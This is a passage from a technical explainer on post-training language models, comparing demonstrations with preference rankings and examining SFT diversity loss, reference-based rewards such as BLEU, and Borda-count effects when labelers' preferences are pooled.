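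Zhang and colleagues therefore hired six freelance writers, all with experience of work such as blog posts and product descriptions, who had passed a test on five articles. They wrote summaries of about 50 words for 100 articles, with three writers to each article. The model was Instruct Davinci, the largest of OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3 models at the time. Crowdworkers rated all three sources:

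| Source of the summaries | Faithfulness (0–1) | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model has a large lead over the references but almost none over people who were paid to write summaries. Six judges compared the model's summaries with the paid writers' side by side, on 100 pairs each, and overall liked them equally, though individual tastes differed widely. A model that "beats human references" may therefore have beaten only the particular people or web pages that the references came from. This may also explain some of Stiennon and colleagues' 61%.

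One of the six judges had also worked as a writer on the project. Like the other writers, this person mostly paraphrased, and the stretches copied from an article averaged 2.5 words, compared with 12.1 in Instruct Davinci's summaries. Yet this judge preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call this an intriguing gap between what annotators prefer when they write and when they evaluate, and suggest that training on human preferences may have exploited it. The evidence is thin, since someone with no preference could easily choose the model's summaries 57 times out of 100 by chance. Even a clear preference would show only that this writer liked a style they didn't use, not that the model's summaries were better.

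### Meta's move from demonstrations to comparisons

Meta's researchers made a similar observation while building Llama 2-Chat. Many of them had at first preferred written demonstrations, which give the model a target for every token, and had thought of reinforcement learning as unstable. After collecting 27,540 demonstrations, they examined 180 examples by hand, comparing the labelers' answers with samples from the model after SFT, and were surprised that the model's answers were often competitive. So they stopped buying demonstrations and put more effort into comparisons, eventually collecting about 1.4 million, or roughly 50 for each demonstration.

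Their explanation closely follows the four premises. Labelers vary widely in how they write, and a model trained with SFT learns the whole range, including the worst. The skill of the best labelers also limits the model's performance. People differ less when they compare two answers, so the reward model quickly learns to give bad answers low scores. The model may also produce answers that even the best labelers would not have thought of, but people can still judge them, much as someone who cannot paint can criticize a painting.

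The check on 180 examples supports only part of this. It suggests that the SFT model already wrote as well as its demonstrators, in which case more demonstrations from the same people would have improved it little. *Llama 2* gives no win rate for the check. Meta also didn't train a second model on better demonstrations to see whether it would write better, so its claim that RLHF is the source of models' superior writing remains a hypothesis. Cost also influenced the decision, and would have favored comparisons even if labelers judged answers no better than they wrote them.

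Meta kept using written answers alongside rankings. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each round of training used new rankings and new SFT data, including answers sampled from the latest models. In some of the rankings, a labeler had improved the best candidate by editing it, so the edited answer came first, the labeler's original choice second, and the rejected answer third. People can often see what is wrong with an answer and fix it, even if they might not have written the rest of it from scratch.

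### Professional work

On longer and more specialized tasks, people's writing was still slightly ahead of the best models' in late 2025. In GDPval, described above, the strongest model Patwardhan and colleagues tested was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as or better than the professional's, so the professional won outright in just over half of the comparisons. Models most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions. Each model had nine comparisons per task, which limits the effect of chance on the average. The graders may sometimes have guessed which deliverables came from a model, because some models had recognizable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

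This result weakens the premise that the candidates include answers better than a labeler would write, but doesn't refute it. A model that ties or wins nearly half the time produces many deliverables better than the professional's, and an expert who ranks several attempts can pick these out. If the model almost never wins, ranking only identifies its least bad attempt, while a demonstration shows it something it cannot yet produce.

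The balance has probably shifted since then, because the performance of OpenAI's models on GDPval had been rising roughly linearly. However, the public figures for 2026 compare models with one another and do not measure how often a professional would beat them. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of the benchmark and ranks models by Elo rating, as in chess. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. By the standard Elo formula, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two.

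Zeinali and colleagues' results for experts who worked with Claude suggest that professionals can still improve a model's output. A developer who wants demonstrations of higher quality than a current model's answers may do better to have experts revise those answers than write new ones from scratch.

### Why a judge may be easier to learn than a writer

A related idea concerns what a model has to learn, and it could hold even if people judged answers and wrote them equally well. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use it to explain why preference training usually gives better results when it uses a reward model than when it adjusts the policy directly. The difference is puzzling because both methods start from the same human choices, and a reward model can lose information about those choices but cannot add any.

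In theory the two routes should end at the same place. A policy $\pi$ implies a score for every answer, namely the logarithm of the probability that it gives the answer:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x,\, y_1 \cdots y_{t-1})$$

When training maximizes a score $r$ plus a bonus for varied answers, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. The algebra is the same as in DPO, with the bonus replacing the penalty for leaving the reference model. For the score $r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$, the best policy is therefore $\pi$ itself. So if reward models can express exactly the same scores as policies, and training finds the best fit to the comparisons in both cases, training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it produces the same policy as direct training.

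In practice, the longer route produced better summaries. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, to summarize Reddit posts. Both routes used the same comparisons, the same starting model and the same DPO algorithm. For the longer route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers then trained the policy on the best and the worst. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the summaries from this route by about 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the researchers used all the human comparisons or only a fraction of them. When they nearly tripled the training data with summaries of further posts, the results barely improved, so the amount of new text alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

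Swamy and colleagues think the reward model has a simpler task to learn than the model that writes answers. They compare the problem to a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right turn at every point. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples than complicated ones, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to train a good judge but not a good writer. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do best by some simple rule, a much smaller set than all policies.

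Two of their experiments tried to remove this advantage. In one, the model wrote summaries of only two words, so producing an answer involved little more than judging one, and the longer route gained only about 1 percentage point. The other replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure that essentially counts how many words of a human reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. Scoring by this measure requires the reference text, and any program that has the text can copy it out, so judging is no simpler than writing. The longer route gave no improvement in this experiment. In a further test with normal summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, which also suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

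Swamy and colleagues present this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Both of their routes use rankings, so their experiments do not compare spending on demonstrations with spending the same amount on rankings. They do cite work that found a similar advantage when developers first learn a reward model from demonstrations. If the hypothesis is right, the advantage should grow with the length and complexity of the task and shrink as the developer collects more comparisons. They have not tested the first prediction, and the advantage showed no sign of shrinking within the data they had.

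### Where judging is no easier

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that judging an answer is no easier than writing one when the task is to answer yes or no, since a labeler who can tell which answer is right can also write it. They argue that judging becomes easier again if the user also wants an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This depends on what the explanation contains. A reader can check an argument if the explanation sets out each step, but if it rests on the results of a vaccine trial, the reader has to find the trial.

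Suppose reading the report of such a trial takes three hours and writing the answer takes another 20 minutes, so a demonstration takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If two candidate answers cite different trials, a labeler needs six hours to verify both. In practice, many labelers would skip the reading and choose the answer that sounds more plausible. This lowers $\rho$ in the calculation above, and the model learns to write answers that sound plausible.

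Checking an answer to a health question can take a lot of work. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 questions to Google and studied the AI Overviews, the model-written answers that appear above the search results. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with a physician-written rubric for each question. Overviews that cited sources had 8.5 on average, but the cited pages supported only an estimated 56.7% of the statements that cited them. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but this advice appeared on none of the cited pages. A labeler would have to open all of these pages to discover the problem, and would still not know whether the advice was sound. Across the dataset, an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources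 supported it.

Judges also need to know the subject. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against the physicians' rubrics because their own coders had no clinical expertise. On a sample of earlier gradings, the model's grades matched physicians' grades slightly more closely (0.707, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the physicians' grades matched one another (0.681). The physicians often disagreed even though they were only deciding whether an answer met a single written criterion, a narrower task than choosing the best answer overall.

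Judging also becomes harder as the answers become more alike. Meta asked its labelers how much better their preferred answer was. Its reward model for helpfulness predicted their choice 80.7% of the time when they called that answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time, close to chance, when they called the difference negligible or were unsure. The labelers also agreed with each other less on similar pairs. If a strong model answers the vaccine prompt twice, its two explanations may be this similar. The nurse who could easily pick the best of seven uneven drafts may then be unable to give a useful preference, although she could still write a third explanation that takes a different approach.

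Leike and colleagues proposed training further models to help evaluate tasks that people cannot judge unaided. In a small example of this, Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a model that checks whether a source supports a statement, on thousands of statements that nobody had time to check by hand. In a sample of 100, its verdicts matched those of human coders 81 times. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, it rejected a statement that the coders had judged supported, so a labeler who relied on it alone would mark down a fair number of sound answers.

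## What a model learns from one reference answer when many would do

SFT datasets commonly pair each prompt with a single demonstration. If the dataset has only a nurse's answer to "Explain how vaccines work", how likely the trained model is to give other good explanations depends partly on the loss, the total number of demonstrations, who wrote them and how often training repeats them.

### What one training step does

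At each position in a text, a model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out how SFT changes these logits. If $f(j)$ is the current probability of token $j$, and the labeler wrote token $i$, one training step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

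$$\Delta_i = \eta\,\big(1 - f(i)\big), \qquad \Delta_j = -\eta\, f(j) \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

The logit of the labeler's token rises by as much as all the others fall together, and the most probable alternatives fall furthest.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with four tokens that have probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and a labeler who wrote the third. Suppose these are possible first words of the vaccine explanation ("Vaccines", "Your", "Imagine" and "In") and the nurse began with "Imagine". With a step size of 1, the logits change by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1, and the probabilities become 26, 22, 43 and 9%. Three such steps on the same word raise the probability of "Imagine" to 74%.

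Training does this at every position in the nurse's answer. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, raising the probability of her answer lowers the combined probability of the others by the same amount, whether or not they are any good. In Li and colleagues' example, the training sentence is "I like coffee", and the training step lowers the logit of "tea" as well as those of words that make no sense there. It lowers the logit of "tea" more because "tea" was already more probable.

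Some other answers, mainly those that resemble the nurse's, may still become more probable. The same parameters produce all of the answers, so training on an explanation that compares the body to a castle can also raise the probability of other castle explanations. But the loss keeps falling until the nurse's exact words have a probability of 1.

### What the loss favors on average

SFT can favor a model that answers in several ways if many writers answer the prompt. Suppose they use four acceptable approaches, with the shares shown below. One model's probabilities match those shares, while another model gives 97% to the first approach and 1% to each of the rest. The table treats each approach as a single outcome and measures loss in bits, so an outcome with probability 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit (0.69 in the units used earlier).

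| Approach | Share of writers | Loss of the matching model | Loss of the 97% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism first | 40% | 1.32 | 0.04 |
| Comparison first | 30% | 1.74 | 6.64 |
| History of smallpox first | 20% | 2.32 | 6.64 |
| Questions and answers | 10% | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Average over writers | | 1.85 | 4.00 |

The matching model does much better on average, and no other model can beat it. If $q$ stands for the writers' shares and $p$ for the model's probabilities, the average loss is

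$$-\sum_k q_k \log_2 p_k = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term, the entropy of the writers' choices, is 1.85 bits here and doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities match the writers' shares. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the model's answers vary as the writers' do.

This is an average over writers, but a dataset with one answer to the vaccine prompt reflects only one of them. If that writer started with the mechanism, the 97% model has a loss of 0.04 bits on the prompt and the matching model has a loss of 1.32 bits.

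### Learning variety from many prompts

One answer per prompt may still be enough if there are many similar prompts. Suppose 1,000 prompts ask how something works (vaccines, tides, mortgages) and a different person answers each. About 400 answers start with the mechanism, 300 with a comparison, and 200 and 100 with two other approaches. If nothing in a prompt indicates which approach its writer took, the model gets the lowest loss by assigning the four approaches probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10% on every prompt. It can then do the same for a prompt it has never seen. Pretraining already works like this, since base models produce varied text even though most passages on the web have a single continuation.

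This is a serious objection to the claim that single references make a model narrow, and a good reason not to buy four answers to every prompt by default. Li and colleagues accept that the problem matters less in pretraining, where datasets are massive, but consider it severe in SFT because the data are fewer and cover less. Pooling also works only if the writers differ and training doesn't let the model memorize which answer goes with which prompt. SFT often falls short on all of these conditions.

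A small set of demonstrations can miss less common ways of answering. If a tenth of writers would use a question-and-answer format, ten demonstrations for similar prompts have a 35% chance of including none in that format, and twenty have a 12% chance. If only one writer in a hundred would take an approach, even a hundred demonstrations have a 37% chance of missing it. InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstrations covered many kinds of request, including stories and summaries, so some kinds probably had only a handful.

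On the first pass over the data, every answer is new, so the model can reduce its loss only by learning what writers generally do. On later passes it can also memorize which answer goes with which prompt, such as a comparison for the tides prompt and a mechanism for the vaccine prompt. The model then overfits, and its loss on held-out demonstrations rises. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, held-out loss began rising after the first pass, although human ratings kept improving.

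These two results are compatible. If the model in the table raises its probability of taking the first approach from 40% to 97%, its average held-out loss more than doubles, yet each explanation it writes is as acceptable as before. A labeler who reads one explanation cannot tell that the model would take the same approach almost every time. Ratings may even rise, because concentrating on the most common kinds of answer also removes rare mistakes. The improvement Ouyang and colleagues observed is therefore a good reason to keep training if the aim is one good answer, but it is not evidence that the model's answers stayed varied.

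Extra passes do not always help, even by this standard. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 5,000 demonstrations, comparing one pass with about eight. The longer training raised the average benchmark scores of two of Alibaba's Qwen models by more than 5 points but lowered the average for Llama 3.1 8B by about 1 point.

When only a few people write the demonstrations, their habits can recur throughout the dataset. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had shared the writing equally, each would have written more than 300 demonstrations, so one person's habit of opening with a comparison could appear hundreds of times. The contractors also worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, which probably made their answers more alike. Some datasets are uniform by design. According to *Optimising Language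 Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), the LIMA dataset has 1,000 varied prompts with answers in a consistent style.

A style guide narrows the model in a different way from overfitting. If the guide requires every writer to start with the mechanism, the shares in the table become 100, 0, 0 and 0%, and the 97% model has the lower loss even on new demonstrations. More demonstrations written under the same guide would not widen the model's range. The developer may want this, since an assistant with a consistent style is easier to test.

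### Evidence of narrowing, and ways to limit it

Researchers often say that SFT reduces the variety of a model's answers, but few had formally tested this until recently. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report that the effect holds across several model families. They tested story continuation and other open-ended prompts, and included three models that had only been pretrained, so that earlier post-training could not obscure the effect of SFT. They attribute the narrowing partly to the model neglecting rare patterns in the demonstrations and partly to it forgetting what it learned in pretraining. Their main dataset, Alpaca, consists of answers generated by a single OpenAI model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to demonstrations from a varied group of people.

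Changing the loss can limit the damage. Li and colleagues first describe a simple procedure that moves probability to the labeler's token only from whichever token is currently most probable, and stops once the labeler's token is the most probable. In the "Imagine" example, small steps of this kind leave the first three words at about 30% each and the fourth still at about 10%. Ordinary SFT raised "Imagine" to 74% after three steps and would have kept raising it.

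Li and colleagues' full method, GEM, is a smoother version of this. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that it is equivalent to ordinary SFT on sharpened probabilities. The corrections are computed as if the model were more certain than it is, so they shrink sooner. When Li and colleagues sampled repeatedly from Llama 3.1 8B, GEM beat ordinary SFT by 5 points on chat and 8 on code generation, and often needed only half as many samples for the same result.

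These gains also matter for rankings, because a model whose responses have become too similar after SFT may give labelers little to choose between. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) found some support for this in mathematics, where encouraging variety during SFT improved the results of later reinforcement learning by an average of 2.06 points for one model and 1.20 for another. These improvements are small and come from tasks with checkable answers, so they are weak evidence about stories or advice.

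### Several answers to the same prompt

A developer can also collect more answers to each prompt. Suppose the vaccine prompt appears in the data with four different explanations. The model can't predict from the prompt which one will follow, so it minimizes its loss by giving each a probability of 25%, however often training repeats them. Even a model that memorizes this data keeps some variety in its answers, which it would lose by memorizing a single explanation.

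Collecting four answers per prompt means that the same number of answers covers only a quarter as many prompts. With a large dataset, one or two passes and many writers, the model probably learns most of the variety by pooling answers across prompts, and the money is better spent on new prompts. Several answers per prompt make more sense for a small dataset that training will repeat many times. They should come from different people, because a nurse who writes a second explanation already understands the request, which saves time, but brings the same habits to it.

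Developers may already have several answers to the same prompt. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) notes that good prompts are harder to collect than answers, so researchers often reuse prompts, and many prompts now have several answers across different datasets. Models can also generate additional answers. In conversation, one remark can have many suitable replies, which researchers call the one-to-many property. *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (2025) describes a method that asks a model for one reply at a time, showing it its earlier replies and requesting one that differs in both wording and meaning.

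### Scoring answers by shared words

A single reference causes a similar problem when developers use it to score answers. The best-known method is BLEU, which researchers designed for machine translation. Its usual form is

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BP is a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference, and equals 1 for the rest.

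If the reference is "Vaccines teach the immune system to recognize a germ", the false sentence "Vaccines teach the immune system to ignore a germ" shares eight of its nine words and gets a BLEU score of 0.66. "A shot shows your body what the bug looks like" is a fair explanation for a child, but it shares no two-word sequence with the reference and scores 0. Adding a second reference, "An injection shows your body what the germ looks like", raises the child's version to 0.47, because BLEU counts matches with either reference. The false sentence still scores 0.66. Extra references reduce the penalty for valid alternatives, but they do not make the score sensitive to meaning.

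Chang and colleagues show that BLEU does surprisingly well at predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, though translation researchers have criticized it for at least twenty years. The studies they cite as finding that it matched human judgment poorly range from a 2006 paper by Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn to a 2022 comparison of metrics subtitled "Stop using BLEU". They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and had other models write references. Users preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score more than 72% of the time with one reference from a strong model, and 74.2% with references from five models. Two reward models reached about 77%, while always choosing the longer answer gave 65.1%. Reference quality mattered more than number, as agreement was only 60.9% when a very small model wrote the references.

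Agreement is much lower on a dataset that controls for length and uses references written by people. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected human-written answers to 438 prompts, along with 1,752 pairs of model answers to the same prompts. Four people judged each pair without seeing the human-written answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each method agreed with these judges. ROUGE is another word-overlap measure, and the model judge is Llama 3.1 70B.

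| Task | ROUGE | Model judge alone | Model judge with written answer | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 52.4 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| Open questions | 57.3 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.5 |
| Writing new text | 58.0 | 64.1 | 70.3 | 66.3 |
| Summarization | 55.0 | 68.0 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Questions about a given passage | 70.3 | 64.8 | 73.0 | 71.9 |
| All eleven tasks | 60.3 | 66.2 | 67.9 | 67.0 |

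Word overlap predicts a judge's choice about as well as a second person does when the answer is in a given passage. For brainstorming, where two good lists may have nothing in common, it is only slightly better than choosing at random, which is right 46.3% of the time rather than 50% because judges could also call a tie.

The gap between the two studies may come partly from how they treat ties, and probably also from who wrote the references. Lyu and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with people's judgments more often when GPT-4 Turbo supplied the references, because models' answers resemble each other in style. Chang and colleagues used only model-written references in their test, so BLEU may have partly measured how closely each answer followed a strong model's style.

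### References as a guide for a model judge

A model judge can use a reference answer to check facts and standards without requiring the same words. In *HREF*, adding the written reference answer to the judge's prompt raised GPT-4's overall agreement with people from 59.4% to 62.6%, and Llama 70B's by 1.7 percentage points. A much smaller Llama model did worse with the reference answer, possibly because it could not use the extra text properly.

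The gains vary by task and judge. With Llama 70B as judge, the written answer helped most on questions about a given passage, but agreement fell on brainstorming and open questions. On writing new text, a clearly open-ended task, agreement rose by 6 points with Llama 70B but fell by about 1 point with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. One written answer therefore isn't a reliable guide to every kind of open-ended request.

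When Lyu and colleagues asked model judges to compare human-written answers directly with models' answers, every judge strongly preferred the models' answers, possibly because of their style. But the same judges agreed with people more often when they had a human answer as context than when they had one from GPT-4 Turbo. People may therefore still write useful references, even if a model judge would rank their answers last.

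Instructions on how to use a reference also make a difference. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested eleven model judges on five datasets of human preferences, mostly with references from GPT-4o. With the researchers' own prompt and no reference, the judges agreed with the human preferences 73.7% of the time on average. Agreement rose to 79.1% when they had a reference and detailed advice on using it, and to 77.7% when they were simply told to choose the answer more like the reference. The judges also agreed with each other more often when they had a reference.

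### References as a source of reward

Any score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, including overlap with a reference. Chang and colleagues tested this with BLEU. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, each answer was scored by BLEU against a single reference, and training raised the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. People wrote slightly under half of the references in the pool of prompts. From this pool, the models trained on the 5,000 prompts where their first attempts had the lowest BLEU scores. The table shows average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, graded by a model.

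| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as reinforcement learning | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU comes close to the reward model on two of the three models and requires no preference rankings. It also didn't noticeably hurt performance on creative tasks, where the 7B Qwen model scored 66.7 with BLEU and 67.2 with the reward model.

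This makes sense because training depends only on how the eight answers compare with each other. If none of them takes the reference's approach, their scores all drop by about the same amount, and the remaining differences come from other things, such as correct facts, format and length. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the world population in 2000, and BLEU gave a higher score to the answer with the correct figure of 6.1 billion. But if one of the eight does take the reference's approach, it gets a higher score for that, even though it may not be a better answer.

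The evidence that BLEU makes better use of references than SFT is weaker. With the same number of training steps, SFT scored higher than BLEU on both Qwen models and almost the same on Llama. The human evaluation was also small. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers. One judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the one trained with a reward model in 67.5% of cases, and the other did in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward model's version in the remaining 47.5%.

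Training with several references per prompt did not clearly help. In a smaller experiment with the 7B Qwen model, five references per prompt gave an average score of 44.2, which was better than any single set written by a new model but below the 45.3 from the original mixture of human and model answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references gave a score of 34.6. They were far longer than the answers being scored, at least in the test on Chatbot Arena. Choosing good references of a suitable length seems to matter more here than having many.

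Shi and colleagues used references in both SFT and preference training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote answers to about 60,000 prompts, for about $40 in total, and two smaller models learned to imitate them. Each model then wrote five new answers per prompt, compared them with each other while consulting the reference, and trained on its best and worst answers with DPO. The results below are scores on two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which again use models as graders.

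| Preference training after SFT | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Own judgments, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Own judgments with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

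Most of the improvement over SFT comes from letting the model compare its own answers, with or without a reference. The reference adds 2 to 6 points, enough to match a trained reward model. Word overlap does worse than the model's own judgments throughout.

The method helped most with coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, the reference still helped Llama considerably, but it helped Qwen less, which had gone through less post-training. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model needs more post-training before it can use a reference well on open-ended requests. Their prompt may also contribute, since it tells the judge to discourage material beyond the reference. If the reference is a short explanation of vaccines for a worried parent, a judge that follows this instruction will mark down an answer that adds the detail about B cells and T cells that a nursing student needs.

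## Answers for different readers

Good answers to the same prompt can suit the same reader equally well, or they can suit different readers. A ten-year-old could learn equally well from an explanation that compares the immune system to guards at a gate and from one that compares it to a team in training. An explanation in terms of B cells and T cells is good for a nursing student but useless to the child. A model can pick at random between the two comparisons without harm, but if it picks at random between the child's explanation and the student's, it will often give a reader the wrong one. Demonstrations and rankings rarely record whether the answers differ in the first way or the second.

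### One prompt, three answers

For "Explain how vaccines work", a labeler might write this for a ten-year-old:

> Your body has tiny defenders that fight germs. A vaccine shows them a harmless bit of a germ so they can practice. If the real germ turns up later, they recognize it and can usually beat it before you feel very sick.

For a worried parent, the same labeler might write:

> A vaccine safely exposes your child's immune system to a weakened or killed germ, one piece of it, or instructions for making that piece. The immune system remembers the germ and can usually prevent a later infection or keep it mild. The shot also contains small amounts of ingredients, such as salts, that keep it stable. A sore arm or a mild fever for a day or two is a common sign that the immune system is responding. A high fever, or one that lasts longer, is a reason to call your doctor. Trouble breathing or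 a swollen face needs emergency help.

A nursing student needs something else:

> Dendritic cells take up the vaccine antigen and present its peptides to T cells in the lymph nodes. Helper T cells then activate B cells that recognize the same antigen, and these B cells become antibody-secreting plasma cells or long-lived memory cells. On re-exposure, memory cells respond faster and with higher-affinity antibodies. Live attenuated vaccines replicate and also produce a strong cytotoxic T-cell response, but they are generally contraindicated in pregnancy and severe immunodeficiency. mRNA vaccines make the patient's cells produce the antigen and cannot replicate.

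The most obvious difference between the answers is vocabulary. Length also varies, but it doesn't always increase with expertise. The student's answer is shorter than the parent's because one technical term can replace a phrase. Each answer also leaves out something that another reader needs. The student's leaves out fever, the parent's leaves out types of cell, and the child's leaves out both. The parent's answer offers reassurance and instructions in a tone that wouldn't suit a textbook.

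In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) observed some of these preferences directly as 16 people, mostly from research and technical backgrounds, explored unfamiliar topics with a chatbot that had a slider for answer complexity. When participants moved the slider towards simpler answers, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter text.

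### The labeler's guess

A labeler who is not the user has to guess who is asking. If the labeler is a nurse who pictures a worried parent, she writes an answer for a parent. The dataset stores only the prompt and her answer, so training treats it as the answer for everyone who types that prompt. Her guess shapes the whole answer but isn't recorded, so the developer can't later pick out the answers meant for parents or learn that she would have written something different for a student.

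Preference rankings contain the same guess about the reader, but it is harder to see. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks why. One answer lists alarming possibilities, including a brain tumor, and urges a visit to the doctor. Another recommends the doctor in a soothing tone, and a third declares the user healthy and suggests sleep. The labeler's preference depends on how they weigh accuracy, referral to experts and reassurance. That probably depends on the user they imagine, since someone who panics easily and someone who ignores symptoms need different answers.

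### What pooled rankings choose

Developers pool rankings from many labelers, and it might seem that their different guesses and needs would then balance out. Suppose 60% of the people who send the vaccine prompt are lay readers and 40% are specialists, and that each labeler judges as one of them would. The candidates are a plain answer, a technical answer and a layered answer, which opens plainly and adds the technical detail further down. The readers value them on a scale from 0 to 10:

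| Answer | Lay readers (60%) | Specialists (40%) | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| Layered | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Technical | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.43 |

The layered answer has the highest average value and serves nobody badly. But lay readers like the plain answer slightly better, so the plain answer beats both the layered answer and the technical answer 60 to 40. In a comparison, a lay reader's 2-point preference counts as much as a specialist's 8-point preference in the other direction.

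Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general result about such cases. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects labelers' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeler is or which reader the labeler has in mind. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which answer $a$ beats answer $b$, averaged over the hidden context, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of candidates, then the Borda count of $a$ is

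$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

When calculating a Borda count, an answer scores 0.5 against itself. The count is named after a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same order. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs orders answers by their Borda counts. The model therefore puts the plain answer first in the example.

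Preference training can greatly amplify this narrow win. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the three 60–40 results gives scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. If the reference model gives each answer equal probability and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective gives the plain answer 93% of the time. Nearly all specialists then get an answer that is useless to them.

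The result also depends on which answers labelers see. If they also see a rambling explanation that both groups value at 5, the plain answer still beats every rival 60 to 40, but the layered answer beats the rambling one 100 to 0. The layered answer's Borda count rises to 0.63, ahead of the plain answer's 0.58, so adding an answer that nobody would choose changes the reward model's favorite. The change happens to help here, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can reject an option that wins every head-to-head contest.

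Labelers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the specialists in the original example pretended to prefer the layered answer to the technical one, the layered answer would win on Borda count, and they would get an answer worth 8 to them instead of 0.

More data of the same kind can't fix the problem. If both groups valued the layered answer at 1 instead of 8, each group would still rank the three answers in the same order, so the comparisons wouldn't change. But the average values would be 6, 1 and 4, and the plain answer really would be best on average. No algorithm can tell these two cases apart from the comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general, and also identify conditions under which a reward model does recover the order of average values, mainly that the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. This might hold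 for labelers who are merely careless, but it doesn't hold for readers with different needs, because the two groups value the plain answer 10 points apart and the layered answer the same.

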